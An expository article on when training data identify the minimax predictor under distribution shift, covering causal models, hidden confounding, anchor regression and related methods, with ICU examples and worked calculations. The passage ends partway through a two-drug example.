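# When training data identify the worst-case optimal predictor, and why unseen shift directions defeat it

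## The prediction problem and what identification means

Statistical prediction usually assumes that the data used to fit a model and the cases it is later applied to follow the same distribution. In practice they often do not, and much research addresses what can still be guaranteed about a predictor when they differ. A common approach is to specify a set of distributions that might occur in use and look for the predictor whose largest expected error over that set is as small as possible. This is called the minimax, or worst-case optimal, predictor. The training data sometimes determine it, but in other cases no amount of training data would.

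In intensive care, for example, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, pooled the records of 400,000 patients from nine databases on three continents to predict events such as acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, differ in how readily they prescribe some drugs, and do not all record the same variables. One database covers only children, but the inputs differ greatly even among adult units. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, compared 48 clinical measurements across one Swiss and two American cohorts. Between any two cohorts, 18 to 29 of the measurements differed significantly in all four of mean, variance, minimum and maximum.

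Risk scores tend to be less accurate at hospitals outside their training data. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, found 572 studies that built such scores, of which only 84 tested them at a new hospital. The AUROC, which is the chance that a patient who deteriorates gets a higher score than one who does not, fell by 0.037 on average at the new hospital, and by more than 0.05 in about half of the cases. In 5.5% of cases it rose by more than 0.05, probably because the new patients were easier to tell apart. A drop may therefore mean that the new patients are harder to predict, or that the relation the model learned no longer holds.

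Londschien and colleagues point out that vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, should have much the same effect on blood pressure in any hospital. But doctors give them to very sick patients, so their use is also associated with death, and the strength of that association depends on local prescribing policy. A model that relies on that association can predict poorly wherever the policy changes.

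### A structural model of the shift

An environment is a setting, such as a hospital, with its own distribution of inputs X and outcome Y. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, distinguishes the observed environments from a much larger class in which the predictor has to work. For example, the data might come from ten countries and the predictions might be for all the others. We can draw conclusions about the larger class only if we describe how its members may differ from the observed environments.

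A structural causal model gives such a description. It is a list of assignments, one per variable, each of which computes the variable from its direct causes and some noise. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work with a model whose two main assignments are

$$X = g(Z) + \eta, \qquad Y = f(X) + \xi .$$

X enters the mechanism for Y through f, the causal function. Z is exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the system influences it. It is an observed source of variation in the inputs, such as the hospital. The noise terms η and ξ have mean zero, but they may depend on each other because unobserved causes H, such as how sick the patient really is, can affect both. This dependence is called hidden confounding.

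For linear models, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, write the same structure as

$$X = A + \eta, \qquad Y = \beta^{*\top} X + \xi .$$

The shift A is the random vector that an environment adds to the inputs, independently of the noise. The coefficient vector β* and the joint distribution of (η, ξ) are the same in every environment. Several papers write A for the exogenous variable, but from here on A means a shift and Z means an exogenous variable.

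An intervention replaces the assignment for X or for Z and leaves the other assignments unchanged. After any such change, Y still equals f(X) + ξ, and ξ keeps its distribution. This rules out some changes that happen in real hospitals, such as a new treatment that acts directly on the outcome or a change in the hidden causes. When Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) simulated shifts in a hidden confounder in *Anchor regression*, the true causal coefficient predicted worse than ordinary least squares at every shift size they tried.

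Christiansen and colleagues require only that the model reproduce the training distribution and that its interventions reproduce the test distributions, so the model need not match the true causal structure. Some of the inputs may in fact be effects of Y, provided that one can rewrite the true system in the model's form.

### Why the best training predictor is not the causal function

Let h be any candidate predictor, and let i be an intervention on X or Z. Substituting Y = f(X) + ξ and expanding the square gives

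$$E_i[(Y-h(X))^2] = E_i[(f(X)-h(X))^2] + E[\xi^2] + 2\,E_i[\xi\,(f(X)-h(X))] .$$

The first term measures how far h departs from the causal function f. The second is irreducible noise, and it has no subscript because interventions don't change it. Confounding enters through the third term. If ξ is independent of X, this term is zero for every h, and no predictor does better than h = f. If X contains information about the hidden causes, a predictor can use it to make the third term negative, and this can reduce the error by more than the first term adds. The predictor with the smallest squared error on the training distribution is the conditional mean, E[Y | X = x] = f(x) + E[ξ | X = x], which differs from f by the expected noise given X.

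A small example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues makes this easy to compute. Let Z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let H and two further noise terms be independent standard normal variables. Then set

$$X = Z + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y .$$

The two values of Z can represent two hospitals with different prescribing habits, with X as a dose, H as unrecorded severity and Y as a later laboratory value. The causal slope is 1. The variance of X is 3 and its covariance with Y is 5, so least squares on the pooled data gives a slope of 5/3. Its mean squared error on the training distribution is 3.67, against 5 for the causal slope. Least squares predicts better there because a high dose is also a sign of a severe case.

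The advantage depends on where the patients come from. In an environment that shifts X by a fixed amount t, the conditional mean of Y given X = x is 2x − t. Average outcomes at the same dose therefore differ by two units between the two training hospitals, although the mechanism that produces Y is identical in both. *Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes the general pattern, in which a shift in Z under hidden confounding can change both the distribution of the inputs and the relation between inputs and outcome. Methods that assume a fixed conditional distribution of Y given X do not cover this. Adding the hospital's label as an input does not help either, because a new hospital has a label that was not in the training data.

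### The minimax problem

Write M for the true model, M(i) for the model after intervention i, and 𝓘 for the set of interventions that might occur in use. The distributions that these interventions produce form the robustness set. The robust risk of a predictor is its largest expected squared error over that set, and the minimax problem is to make this as small as possible over a class 𝓕 of allowed functions:

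$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{F}} \; \sup_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \; E_{M(i)}[(Y-h(X))^2] .$$

In the example, suppose a new hospital may shift X by any amount t up to some bound in absolute value. For any slope, the worst case occurs at the bound, so the robust risk can be minimised by hand.

| Largest allowed shift | Minimax slope | Its robust risk | Robust risk of least squares (5/3) | Robust risk of the causal slope (1) |
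|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.22 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 5 |
| √5 ≈ 2.24 | 1.29 | 4.43 | 5.44 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 4.96 | 47.67 | 5 |
| unlimited | 1 | 5 | unlimited | 5 |

Least squares is minimax for shifts as large as those in training. Beyond a shift of 2, it does worse than the causal slope, and its error grows with the square of the shift. For every finite bound on the shift, some non-causal slope has a lower worst-case error than the causal one, but the difference is negligible once the bound reaches 10.

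Another popular robustness set contains all distributions within a given distance of the training distribution, but interventions can produce test distributions far outside any such set. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) uses no causal model and admits every distribution whose second moments stay below a bound computed from two training environments. The robust risk of a linear predictor is then a function of the training moments, so it is identified by construction. But we cannot tell from the two training environments whether the next hospital's distribution belongs to the set.

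### When the causal function is the minimax predictor

The causal function f has error E[ξ²] under every intervention on X or Z, because the first and third terms of the decomposition are zero when h = f. No other predictor is guaranteed to have constant error under these interventions. Christiansen and colleagues give two conditions under which this property makes f worst-case optimal.

An intervention is confounding-removing if it makes X independent of the hidden causes, as a trial that sets the dose by lottery would. Under such an intervention the third term vanishes for every h, so no predictor can have an error below E[ξ²]. If 𝓘 contains even one confounding-removing intervention, then every predictor has a robust risk of at least E[ξ²]. The causal function attains that value, so it is a minimax predictor. The argument does not depend on linearity.

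The other condition, for linear models, is that the interventions make X vary without limit in every direction (formally, the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ] has no upper bound over 𝓘). The causal function is then the only minimax predictor. The proof uses the fact that any function whose robust risk is no larger than that of f stays within 4 Var(ξ) of f in mean squared distance, under every intervention in the set. Two different linear functions cannot stay that close under every intervention if the inputs vary without limit in every direction.

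Neither condition holds when the shifts are bounded and leave the confounding in place, which is probably the more common situation. A non-causal predictor can then do better than the causal one, as in the middle rows of the table. The gain depends on having the right 𝓘. The slope of 1.29 is optimal for shifts up to √5, but under a shift of 10 its error is about 12.2, while the causal slope's error stays at 5.

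No training set can confirm that 𝓘 is right. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) face the same problem in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*. They assume that for some subset of the inputs, the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments, and they prove that prediction from the subset is worst-case optimal over the distributions that share this property. One can test the assumption across the training environments, but it remains an assumption for the test environment. They doubt that anyone can say much about unseen environments without an assumption of this kind.

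### Observational equivalence and identification

After the analyst has chosen 𝓘, the minimax problem still depends on the true model M, which is unknown. The data provide information only about P_M, the distribution of the observed variables in training. Two models are observationally equivalent if they produce the same training distributions. Kostin and colleagues require only equal means and covariances, because the squared error of a linear predictor depends on nothing else. Equivalent models can imply different distributions under an intervention, and therefore different minimax predictors.

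The running example shows how widely they can differ. In a single hospital with Z fixed at 0, X has variance 2 and the regression of Y on X has slope 2. In the model above, the causal slope is 1 and confounding accounts for the rest. Another model has a causal slope of 2, no confounding, and independent noise of variance 3. Both models produce the same bivariate normal distribution of X and Y.

If shifts can be as large as 10, the minimax slope in the first model is 1.02, with a robust risk of 4.96, while a slope of 2 has a robust risk of 103. In the rival model the minimax slope is 2, with a robust risk of 3, while a slope of 1.02 has a robust risk of about 101. Any slope, including a compromise between these two, has a robust risk at least 24.5 above the optimum in one of the two models. With suitable noise, any other number could also be the causal slope behind the same data.

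A quantity is identified if it has the same value in all observationally equivalent models. Christiansen and colleagues adapt this idea to prediction in their definition of distribution generalization. Fix a class 𝓜 of models that the analyst considers possible. The training distribution P_M, together with 𝓜, admits distribution generalization to 𝓘 if for every ε > 0 there is a function h_ε in 𝓕 such that, for all models M̃ in 𝓜 with P_M̃ = P_M,

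$$\Big|\, \sup_{i \in \mathcal{I}} E_{\tilde M(i)}[(Y-h_\varepsilon(X))^2] \;-\; \inf_{h \in \mathcal{F}} \, \sup_{i \in \mathcal{I}} E_{\tilde M(i)}[(Y-h(X))^2] \,\Big| \le \varepsilon .$$

The definition requires a single function whose robust risk is within ε of the best possible in every model that fits the training distribution. If the function could be chosen separately for each model, a nearly optimal one would always exist and the condition would hold trivially. In the single-hospital example, no function meets this condition when ε is below 24.5.

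The definition only requires getting arbitrarily close to the best value, so an exact minimax predictor need not exist. The best value can also differ between candidate models. Identification holds if all the candidate models give the same distribution of (X, Y) under each intervention in 𝓘, because the minimax problem is then the same for all of them, but this condition is not necessary.

Identifying the causal function f is different from identifying the minimax predictor. Anchor regression, a linear method, finds the minimax predictor for certain shifts even when the data do not determine the causal coefficients. Conversely, impossibility theorems show that in some cases the data determine f on all the training inputs but do not determine a minimax predictor.

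The definition takes P_M as known exactly, as if the analyst had unlimited data. Real samples add estimation error, which more patients would reduce, but more patients would not help the analyst choose between models that share P_M. With ten million more records from the hospital with Z = 0, the analyst could estimate the slope of 2 very precisely, but both models would still fit equally well. Records from a second hospital, known to differ only in Z, would distinguish the two models. If the average dose there is one unit higher, the average outcome is one unit higher under the first model and two units higher under the rival.

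## Linear models: test shifts inside the span of the training shifts

In a linear model, the training data determine the minimax predictor if the test shifts stay within the span of the directions in which the training environments shifted the inputs. Every model that fits the training data then has the same minimax predictor, however large the test shifts are.

### The robust risk and its minimiser

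In the linear shift model, X = A + η and Y = β*ᵀX + ξ. We write Σ_η for the covariance matrix of η, Σ_ηξ for the vector of covariances between η and ξ, and σ² for the variance of ξ. Hidden confounding makes Σ_ηξ nonzero.

A candidate predictor with coefficient vector b has the residual

$$Y - b^\top X = (\beta^*-b)^\top (A+\eta) + \xi .$$

Squaring this and taking expectations gives four terms, because A is independent of noise that has mean zero:

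$$E[(Y-b^\top X)^2] = (\beta^*-b)^\top E[AA^\top](\beta^*-b) + (\beta^*-b)^\top \Sigma_\eta(\beta^*-b) + 2(\beta^*-b)^\top\Sigma_{\eta\xi} + \sigma^2 .$$

The shift enters only the first term, and only through its second-moment matrix E[AAᵀ], which combines its mean and variance. Kostin and colleagues therefore allow every test shift with E[AAᵀ] ⪯ M_test, where the analyst chooses the matrix M_test. This means the mean squared shift along any direction u is at most uᵀM_test u. If M_test is zero along some direction, the inputs cannot shift in that direction.

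For every b, the worst allowed shift is one whose second moment equals M_test. The robust risk is then

$$R_{\text{rob}}(b) = (\beta^*-b)^\top (M_{\text{test}}+\Sigma_\eta)(\beta^*-b) + 2(\beta^*-b)^\top\Sigma_{\eta\xi} + \sigma^2 ,$$

which is quadratic in b. Setting its gradient to zero gives the minimax predictor and its risk:

$$b_{\text{rob}} = \beta^* + (M_{\text{test}}+\Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi}, \qquad R_{\text{rob}}(b_{\text{rob}}) = \sigma^2 - \Sigma_{\eta\xi}^\top (M_{\text{test}}+\Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi} .$$

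The minimax predictor equals the causal coefficients plus a correction that uses the confounding. The correction shrinks as the allowed shifts grow, because the inputs then carry less reliable information about the hidden causes. In the dosing example of the previous section, Σ_η = 2, Σ_ηξ = 2 and σ² = 5. If the shift is at most t, the minimax slope is 1 + 2/(2 + t²), which matches the table in that section.

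### Why the training data determine the minimax predictor

The formula for b_rob contains β* and Σ_ηξ, and the training data may leave both of them open. To see what the data do reveal, suppose that one training environment is an unshifted reference with A = 0, and write M_e for the second-moment matrix of the shift in environment e. In the reference environment,

$$E[XX^\top] = \Sigma_\eta, \qquad E[XY] = \Sigma_\eta\beta^* + \Sigma_{\eta\xi} .$$

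In environment e, the first of these moments is larger by M_e and the second by M_eβ*, so subtracting the reference moments gives both quantities for every training environment. Together they determine the component of β* in S, the span of the training shifts, which is the range of the sum of the matrices M_e.

The data leave the rest of β* open. Take any vector α orthogonal to S, and consider a rival model with causal coefficients β* + α and outcome noise ξ − αᵀη. Its outcome is

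$$(\beta^*+\alpha)^\top X + \xi - \alpha^\top\eta = Y + \alpha^\top A .$$

In training, A always lies in S, so αᵀA = 0 and the rival model gives every patient the same outcome as the true one. No amount of training data can distinguish the two models. Kostin and colleagues show that, up to means and covariances, every observationally equivalent model has this form.

The same equation explains why the ambiguity can be harmless. If the test shifts also lie in S, then αᵀA = 0 at test time too, and the two models make the same predictions about the new environment. One can check this in the formula. Moving from the true model to the rival changes the minimax predictor by

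$$(M_{\text{test}}+\Sigma_\eta)^{-1} M_{\text{test}}\,\alpha ,$$

which is zero when the range of M_test lies in S. The robust risk of any b is also identified in that case. It equals the error of b in the reference environment plus (β^S − b)ᵀM_test(β^S − b), where β^S is the component of β* in S, and the training data determine both parts.

A version of the dosing example with two drugs makes this concrete. Let the doses and the outcome follow

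$$X_1 = Z + H + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = H + \varepsilon_2, \qquad Y = X_1 + X_2 + 2H + \varepsilon_Y ,$$

with independent standard normal H and ε terms. One hospital has Z = 0 and the other has Z = 1, so they differ only in how much of the first drug they give. The causal coefficients are (1, 1). A rival model has coefficients (1, 2) and outcome noise H + ε_Y − ε₂, and it fits both hospitals equally well.

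Suppose that a new hospital may shift the first dose by up to √5. Σ_ηξ is (2, 2) in the true model and (1, 0) in the rival model, but the formula gives the coefficients (1.15, 1.92) in both, and the robust risk is 2.85 in both. An analyst can therefore find the best predictor without knowing whether the effect of the second drug is 1 or 2. This would fail if the new hospital also changed its dosing of the second drug.

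An unshifted reference environment is convenient but not required. Without one, Kostin and colleagues pick any training environment as the reference and build S from the differences between it and the others. The guarantee then covers test shifts relative to that environment. If Z is observed, no reference is needed, because the data show directly how the inputs move with Z.

### The anchor regression theorem

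Anchor regression finds the minimax predictor for one family of shifts by adding a penalty to least squares. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove its guarantee in a model that also lets Z act on the outcome and on the hidden causes H:

$$\begin{pmatrix} X\\ Y\\ H\end{pmatrix} = B\begin{pmatrix} X\\ Y\\ H\end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon + \mathbf{M}Z .$$

The matrix B contains the direct effects among the variables, and the shift matrix **M** describes how Z enters each equation. All variables have mean zero, and Z is independent of ε. I − B is invertible, so the system has a unique solution. A test environment replaces **M**Z with another shift v, which propagates through the system.

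Let P_Z denote the best linear prediction from Z. For a chosen γ ≥ 0, anchor regression minimises

$$E\big[\big((Y-b^\top X) - P_Z(Y-b^\top X)\big)^2\big] + \gamma\, E\big[\big(P_Z(Y-b^\top X)\big)^2\big] .$$

When Z is a set of hospital indicators, P_Z(Y − bᵀX) is the mean residual of each hospital. The first term is the average residual variance within hospitals, and the second is the average of the hospitals' squared mean residuals. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error. A larger γ more heavily penalizes predictions that are systematically too high in one hospital and too low in another.

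The theorem states that, for every b, this objective equals the largest expected squared error over all shifts v with

$$vv^\top \preceq \gamma\,\mathbf{M}E[ZZ^\top]\mathbf{M}^\top .$$

The proof takes five steps.

1. Solving the system for (X, Y, H) shows that the residual is a fixed linear function of noise plus shift: Y − bᵀX = r_bᵀ(ε + **M**Z). The vector r_b depends on b and B, but not on the environment.
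2. Because ε is uncorrelated with Z, the part of the residual that Z predicts is r_bᵀ**M**Z, and the remainder is r_bᵀε. The training data therefore show the size of each part, although B, **M** and r_b are unknown.
3. Under a test shift v, the residual is r_bᵀ(ε + v), with the same r_b and the same noise distribution. Its expected square is E[(r_bᵀε)²] + (r_bᵀv)².
4. Write K for γ**M**E[ZZᵀ]**M**ᵀ. The condition vvᵀ ⪯ K implies (r_bᵀv)² ≤ r_bᵀK r_b, and the right-hand side equals γE[(r_bᵀ**M**Z)²], which is the second term of the objective.
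5. The shift v = K r_b / √(r_bᵀK r_b) attains this bound, and it satisfies the condition by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If r_bᵀK r_b = 0, the bound is zero and v = 0 attains it.

*CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) uses this argument to prove a slightly more general theorem. The theorem requires only that Z and ε are uncorrelated, so the amount of noise may differ between hospitals. The bound then depends on the noise averaged over the training hospitals, so a particularly noisy hospital can have a larger error than the bound even if its shift lies inside the protected set.

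In the example with one drug, γ = 0 gives a slope of 2, γ = 1 gives the least squares slope of 5/3, and the slope approaches the causal value of 1 as γ grows. At a shift of 1.8, the slopes 2, 5/3 and 1 have errors of 6.24, 4.66 and 5. With γ = 3.24, the square of the shift, the slope is 1.38 and the error is 4.24. The estimator is ordinary least squares after multiplying the part of each variable that Z predicts by √γ.

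Analysts still have to choose γ. If X, Y and Z are jointly Gaussian, Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that anchor regression also minimises a quantile of the error across values of Z. Setting γ = 3.84, for instance, minimises the 95th percentile. Small environments limit the achievable protection in practice. With n patients per hospital, the estimated squared mean residual is too large by the residual variance divided by n, and Londschien points out that this caps the effective γ at about n.

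Since Z may act directly on Y or H, the protected set can include shifts in those variables, but only in the combinations that Z produced in training. The training data then generally don't identify the causal coefficients, and the analyst may not want them anyway. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which smoking affects both a patient's current health and a long-term outcome. Suppose one unit of smoking changes current health by p and the outcome directly by q, while one unit of current health changes the outcome by c. The best slope for predicting the outcome from current health is c if nobody smokes, but it approaches c + q/p as the variation in smoking grows without limit.

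In the simulation by Rothenhäusler and colleagues with shifts in a hidden confounder, anchor regression with γ = 5 predicted slightly worse than least squares for small shifts. But its error grew only slowly as the shifts got larger, and it predicted better than least squares for medium and large shifts.

### Larger shifts in the same directions

Increasing γ stretches the protected set by a factor of √γ in every direction it already covers, but in the linear shift model the minimax risk stays bounded. Any predictor that agrees with β* on S removes the shift from its residual, so its error is the same for all shifts in S, whatever their size. The causal coefficients are one such predictor, with error σ², so the minimax risk never exceeds σ².

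In the example with two drugs, the minimax risk is 2.33 if the new hospital does not shift the first dose. It rises to 2.60 for shifts up to 1, 2.85 for shifts up to √5 and 2.99 for shifts up to 10, and it approaches 3 as the bound on the shift grows. The least squares coefficients from the unshifted hospital are (1.67, 1.67), and their error at a shift of 10 is 46.8. Kostin and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with Gaussian data. As γ increased, the worst-case error of anchor regression levelled off while that of least squares grew linearly.

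The limiting coefficients in this example are (1, 2), while the causal coefficients are (1, 1). Large shifts in the first dose force its coefficient to the causal value. The second dose does not shift, so the predictor can still use it as a sign of severity, which reduces the error from 5 to 3. Robustness to arbitrarily large shifts therefore requires the causal coefficients only in the directions that can shift.

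The bound may fail when Z acts directly on the outcome or on hidden causes. If one component of Z changes Y but not the inputs, every predictor's residual moves with that component, and the best worst-case error grows linearly in γ. Oberst and colleagues note that a predictor with a stable error may not exist in such cases. The anchor regression theorem still holds for any finite γ.

### What adds directions to the protected set

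Raising γ does not add directions. New directions can come from environments that move the inputs in other ways, or from a method that uses between-environment differences that anchor regression ignores.

With hospital indicators as Z, anchor regression penalises only differences in mean residuals. Berarducci and colleagues work out what this means for two environments with n₁ and n₂ observations, where Z is binary. The penalty is proportional to

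$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,\big(\bar r_2(b) - \bar r_1(b)\big)^2 ,$$

where r̄₁ and r̄₂ are the mean residuals. As γ grows, anchor regression thus imposes a single restriction, namely that the two means are equal. This is one linear equation, however many coefficients b has. Among its solutions, anchor regression picks the one with the smallest pooled error. In general, k environments that differ only in their means can reveal at most k − 1 directions, so covering d inputs takes at least d + 1 environments.

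**Changes in variance.** Environments can also differ in how much the inputs vary. *Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients* (DRIG) is a method that uses these differences as well. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, define it as the minimiser of

$$R_0(b) + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e \big(R_e(b) - R_0(b)\big) ,$$

where R_e is the expected squared error in environment e, the weights ω_e sum to one, and environment 0 is a reference in which the second moments of the noise are smallest. In the linear shift model with an unshifted reference, R_e(b) − R_0(b) equals (β* − b)ᵀM_e(β* − b). The objective is therefore exactly the robust risk for

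$$M_{\text{test}} = \gamma \sum_e \omega_e M_e .$$

DRIG can protect against shifts in every direction in S because M_e includes the variance of the shift as well as its mean, while anchor regression protects only against shifts in directions where the means differ. Suppose the two hospitals in the example give the same average dose of the second drug, but the second hospital varies it more from patient to patient. Anchor regression then covers only shifts in the dose of the first drug, whereas DRIG covers shifts in both doses. If the environments differ only in their means, the two methods coincide.

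The model of Shen and colleagues is broader than the linear shift model because it also allows interventions on the outcome and the hidden causes. But it assumes that the noise in the reference environment has the smallest second moment in every direction. They also give a weaker version of this assumption, in which one group of environments has sufficiently stronger interventions than the rest.

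**Two environments without a reference.** The causal regularization of Berarducci and colleagues does without this ordering. Let G₁ and G₂ be the second-moment matrices of the inputs in two environments, and let c₁ and c₂ be the corresponding vectors E[XY]. As γ grows, the estimator approaches the solutions of

$$(G_1 - G_2)\,b = c_1 - c_2 ,$$

which contains as many independent restrictions as the rank of G₁ − G₂. Some eigenvalues of this matrix may be negative, because the first environment can vary more in one direction and the second in another. The method replaces them by their absolute values, so that a difference of either sign enlarges the protected set.

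In one of their simulations, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, so the causal coefficients are (1, 0). One environment shifts X₁ and the other shifts X₂. Causal regularization approached (1, 0) as γ grew, while anchor regression with a binary Z converged to different coefficients. The extra information again comes from differences that occurred in training. In any direction that G₁ − G₂ maps to zero, increasing γ does not enlarge the protected set, and the bound stays at the average second moment of the two environments.

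### What changes only the shape

Anchor regression protects against shifts within an ellipsoid whose proportions follow the average second moment of the training shifts. This ellipsoid can fit poorly when a few environments have large shifts. Londschien gives an example with two inputs in which 90% of the training data come from environments with shifts of ±(1, 0), and 10% from environments with shifts of ±(0, 3). The average second moment is 0.9 in both directions, so the ellipsoid is a circle. The circle needs a radius of 3 to include the rare shifts, which requires γ = 10. It then also includes shifts of 3 in the first input, although no training shift in that input exceeds 1, and protecting against these larger shifts reduces accuracy in the common environments.

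His remedy is to replace the average of the squared mean residuals with their conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average over the worst fraction α of environments. The proof of the anchor regression theorem still works, except that E[ZZᵀ] becomes an average under new weights on the environments, each at most 1/α times its original value. The protected set is the union of the ellipsoids that all such weights produce. When α is no larger than the smallest environment's share of the data, this union is the convex hull of the training shifts and their negatives, scaled by √γ. In the example with γ = 1, it is a diamond with corners at ±(1, 0) and ±(0, 3).

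CVaR anchor regression therefore covers rare shifts without expanding the protected set equally in all directions, but the set still covers the same directions as before. Londschien proves that this set always lies inside that of ordinary anchor regression with γ/α in place of γ. If the training shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as a Gaussian, the method amounts to anchor regression with a larger γ, but its estimates vary more for the same expected error.

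An analyst who knows something about the coming shift can use targeted anchor regression, proposed by Oberst and colleagues, which takes a mean and a covariance matrix for the future value of Z as inputs. In their linear model, the expected residual of any predictor is a linear function of Z. The training data determine its coefficients, so the analyst can compute the expected error for any such mean and covariance. Minimising this error also minimises the worst-case error over an ellipsoid centred at the specified mean. The ellipsoid can have any proportions, so the analyst can ask for extra protection in a direction in which Z varied little during training. But Z must have varied somewhat in that direction, or the data would not determine how the residual responds to it. The inputs still shift only through Z, and therefore only in directions that Z can produce.

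### Noisy measurements of Z

So far Z has been observed exactly. Often the analyst only has a proxy W, such as a survey answer that reflects socioeconomic status with some error. Oberst and colleagues show that using W in place of Z shrinks the protected set. For a single Z with variance 1, anchor regression covers interventions that set Z to a value with mean square up to γ. With the proxy, this limit falls to

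$$1 + (\gamma-1)\rho ,$$

where ρ is the share of the variance of W that comes from Z. If γ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 3 instead of 5.

An analyst who knew ρ could compensate by raising γ to 9. But the distribution of X, Y and W does not generally determine ρ, and models that fit it equally well can have different minimax predictors for the intended set. Identification then fails even though the shift is in a direction that occurred in training. The data show how the residual moves with W, but not how far a given change in Z would move it. If Z has several components, the noise can differ between them, and then no single γ restores the original shape.

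A second proxy solves this if its measurement error is independent of the first. Let W₁ = k₁Z + e₁ and W₂ = k₂Z + e₂, and let R be the residual of a candidate predictor. Then

$$\frac{E[RW_1]\,E[RW_2]}{E[W_1W_2]} = \frac{k_1k_2\,E[RZ]^2}{k_1k_2\,E[Z^2]} = \frac{E[RZ]^2}{E[Z^2]} ,$$

and the right-hand side is exactly the penalty that anchor regression would use if Z were observed. The measurement errors cancel because they are independent of each other and of everything else. For several components of Z, the matrix version of this formula requires each proxy to have as many components as Z and to respond to every direction in which Z varies. If a single proxy misses one of these directions, raising γ adds no protection there beyond what least squares already provides.

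## Linear models: test shifts outside the span of the training shifts

If a new environment can shift the inputs in a direction outside S, the training data no longer determine the minimax predictor. Models that agree in every training environment then imply different outcomes in the new one and have different minimax predictors. Kostin and colleagues prove this and describe exactly which models and predictors remain possible.

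### All the models that fit

The previous section built a rival to the true model by taking a vector α orthogonal to S, adding it to the causal coefficients, and subtracting αᵀη from the outcome noise. The rival has the same training distributions as the true model, but its covariance between input noise and outcome noise is Σ_ηξ − Σ_ηα instead of Σ_ηξ, and its outcome noise variance is σ² − 2αᵀΣ_ηξ + αᵀΣ_ηα instead of σ².

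To see why there are no other rivals, up to means and covariances, let β̃ be the coefficients of any model that fits the training data, and suppose that one training environment is unshifted.

1. As the previous section showed, the training data determine Σ_η and, for every environment e, both M_e and M_eβ*. The candidate has to match them, so M_e(β̃ − β*) = 0 for every e. The difference α = β̃ − β* is therefore orthogonal to S.
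2. In the unshifted environment, E[XY] = Σ_ηβ* + Σ_ηξ. Adding α to the coefficients raises the first term by Σ_ηα, so the noise covariance has to fall by the same amount.
3. The value of E[Y²] then fixes the variance of the outcome noise.

One of the equivalent models has β^S, the component of β* in S, as its causal coefficients, and we write Σ^S_ηξ and σ²_S for its noise moments. The training data determine all three quantities. The possible parameters are then

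$$\Big(\beta^S+\alpha,\;\; \Sigma^S_{\eta\xi}-\Sigma_\eta\alpha,\;\; \sigma_S^2-2\alpha^\top\Sigma^S_{\eta\xi}+\alpha^\top\Sigma_\eta\alpha\Big), \qquad \alpha \perp S ,$$

and substituting them into the formula for the minimax predictor gives the possible minimax predictors:

$$b_{\text{rob}}(\alpha) = \beta^S + (M_{\text{test}}+\Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\Sigma^S_{\eta\xi} + (M_{\text{test}}+\Sigma_\eta)^{-1}M_{\text{test}}\,\alpha .$$

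Only the last term depends on α. It is zero for every α orthogonal to S exactly when the range of M_test lies in S. The condition from the previous section is therefore necessary as well as sufficient, provided that every such α is possible. The possible minimax predictors form a line in coefficient space if there is one new direction, and a plane if there are two.

### A worked example

Let X₁ and X₂ be the doses of two drugs, measured from their usual levels. The training hospitals include an unshifted one, and the others shift only the first dose. The covariance matrix of the input noise is the identity. Consider two models:

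| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal coefficients | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Covariance of input noise with outcome noise | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 0) |
| Variance of outcome noise | 2 | 1 |

In model 1, the second drug has no effect on the outcome, but doctors give more of it to patients whose outcome would be higher anyway. In model 2, each unit of the drug raises the outcome by 1, and its dose is unconfounded. The construction turns model 1 into model 2 when α = (0, 1). The noise covariance becomes (0.5, 1) − (0, 1) = (0.5, 0), and the noise variance becomes 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

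Both models give E[XY] = (1.5, 1) and E[Y²] = 4 in the unshifted hospital. If another training hospital shifts the first dose by an amount with mean a and second moment m, both models give an average outcome of a, E[XY] = (1.5 + m, 1), and E[Y²] = 4 + m. The two models therefore fit the training data equally well.

Now suppose that a new hospital may shift the second dose with a second moment of up to 9, for instance by giving every patient three units more. Then M_test + Σ_η is diagonal with entries 1 and 10. The minimax predictor is

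- (1, 0) + (0.5/1, 1/10) = (1.5, 0.1) in model 1, and
- (1, 1) + (0.5/1, 0/10) = (1.5, 1) in model 2.

In model 1, the second dose helps predict the outcome only because it reflects the hidden causes. The new hospital's shift obscures most of that signal, so the best predictor nearly ignores the dose. In model 2, the extra units themselves raise the outcome, so the predictor should not ignore them.

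| Predictor | Robust risk if model 1 is true | Robust risk if model 2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0.1) | 1.65 | 8.85 |
| (1.5, 1) | 9.75 | 0.75 |

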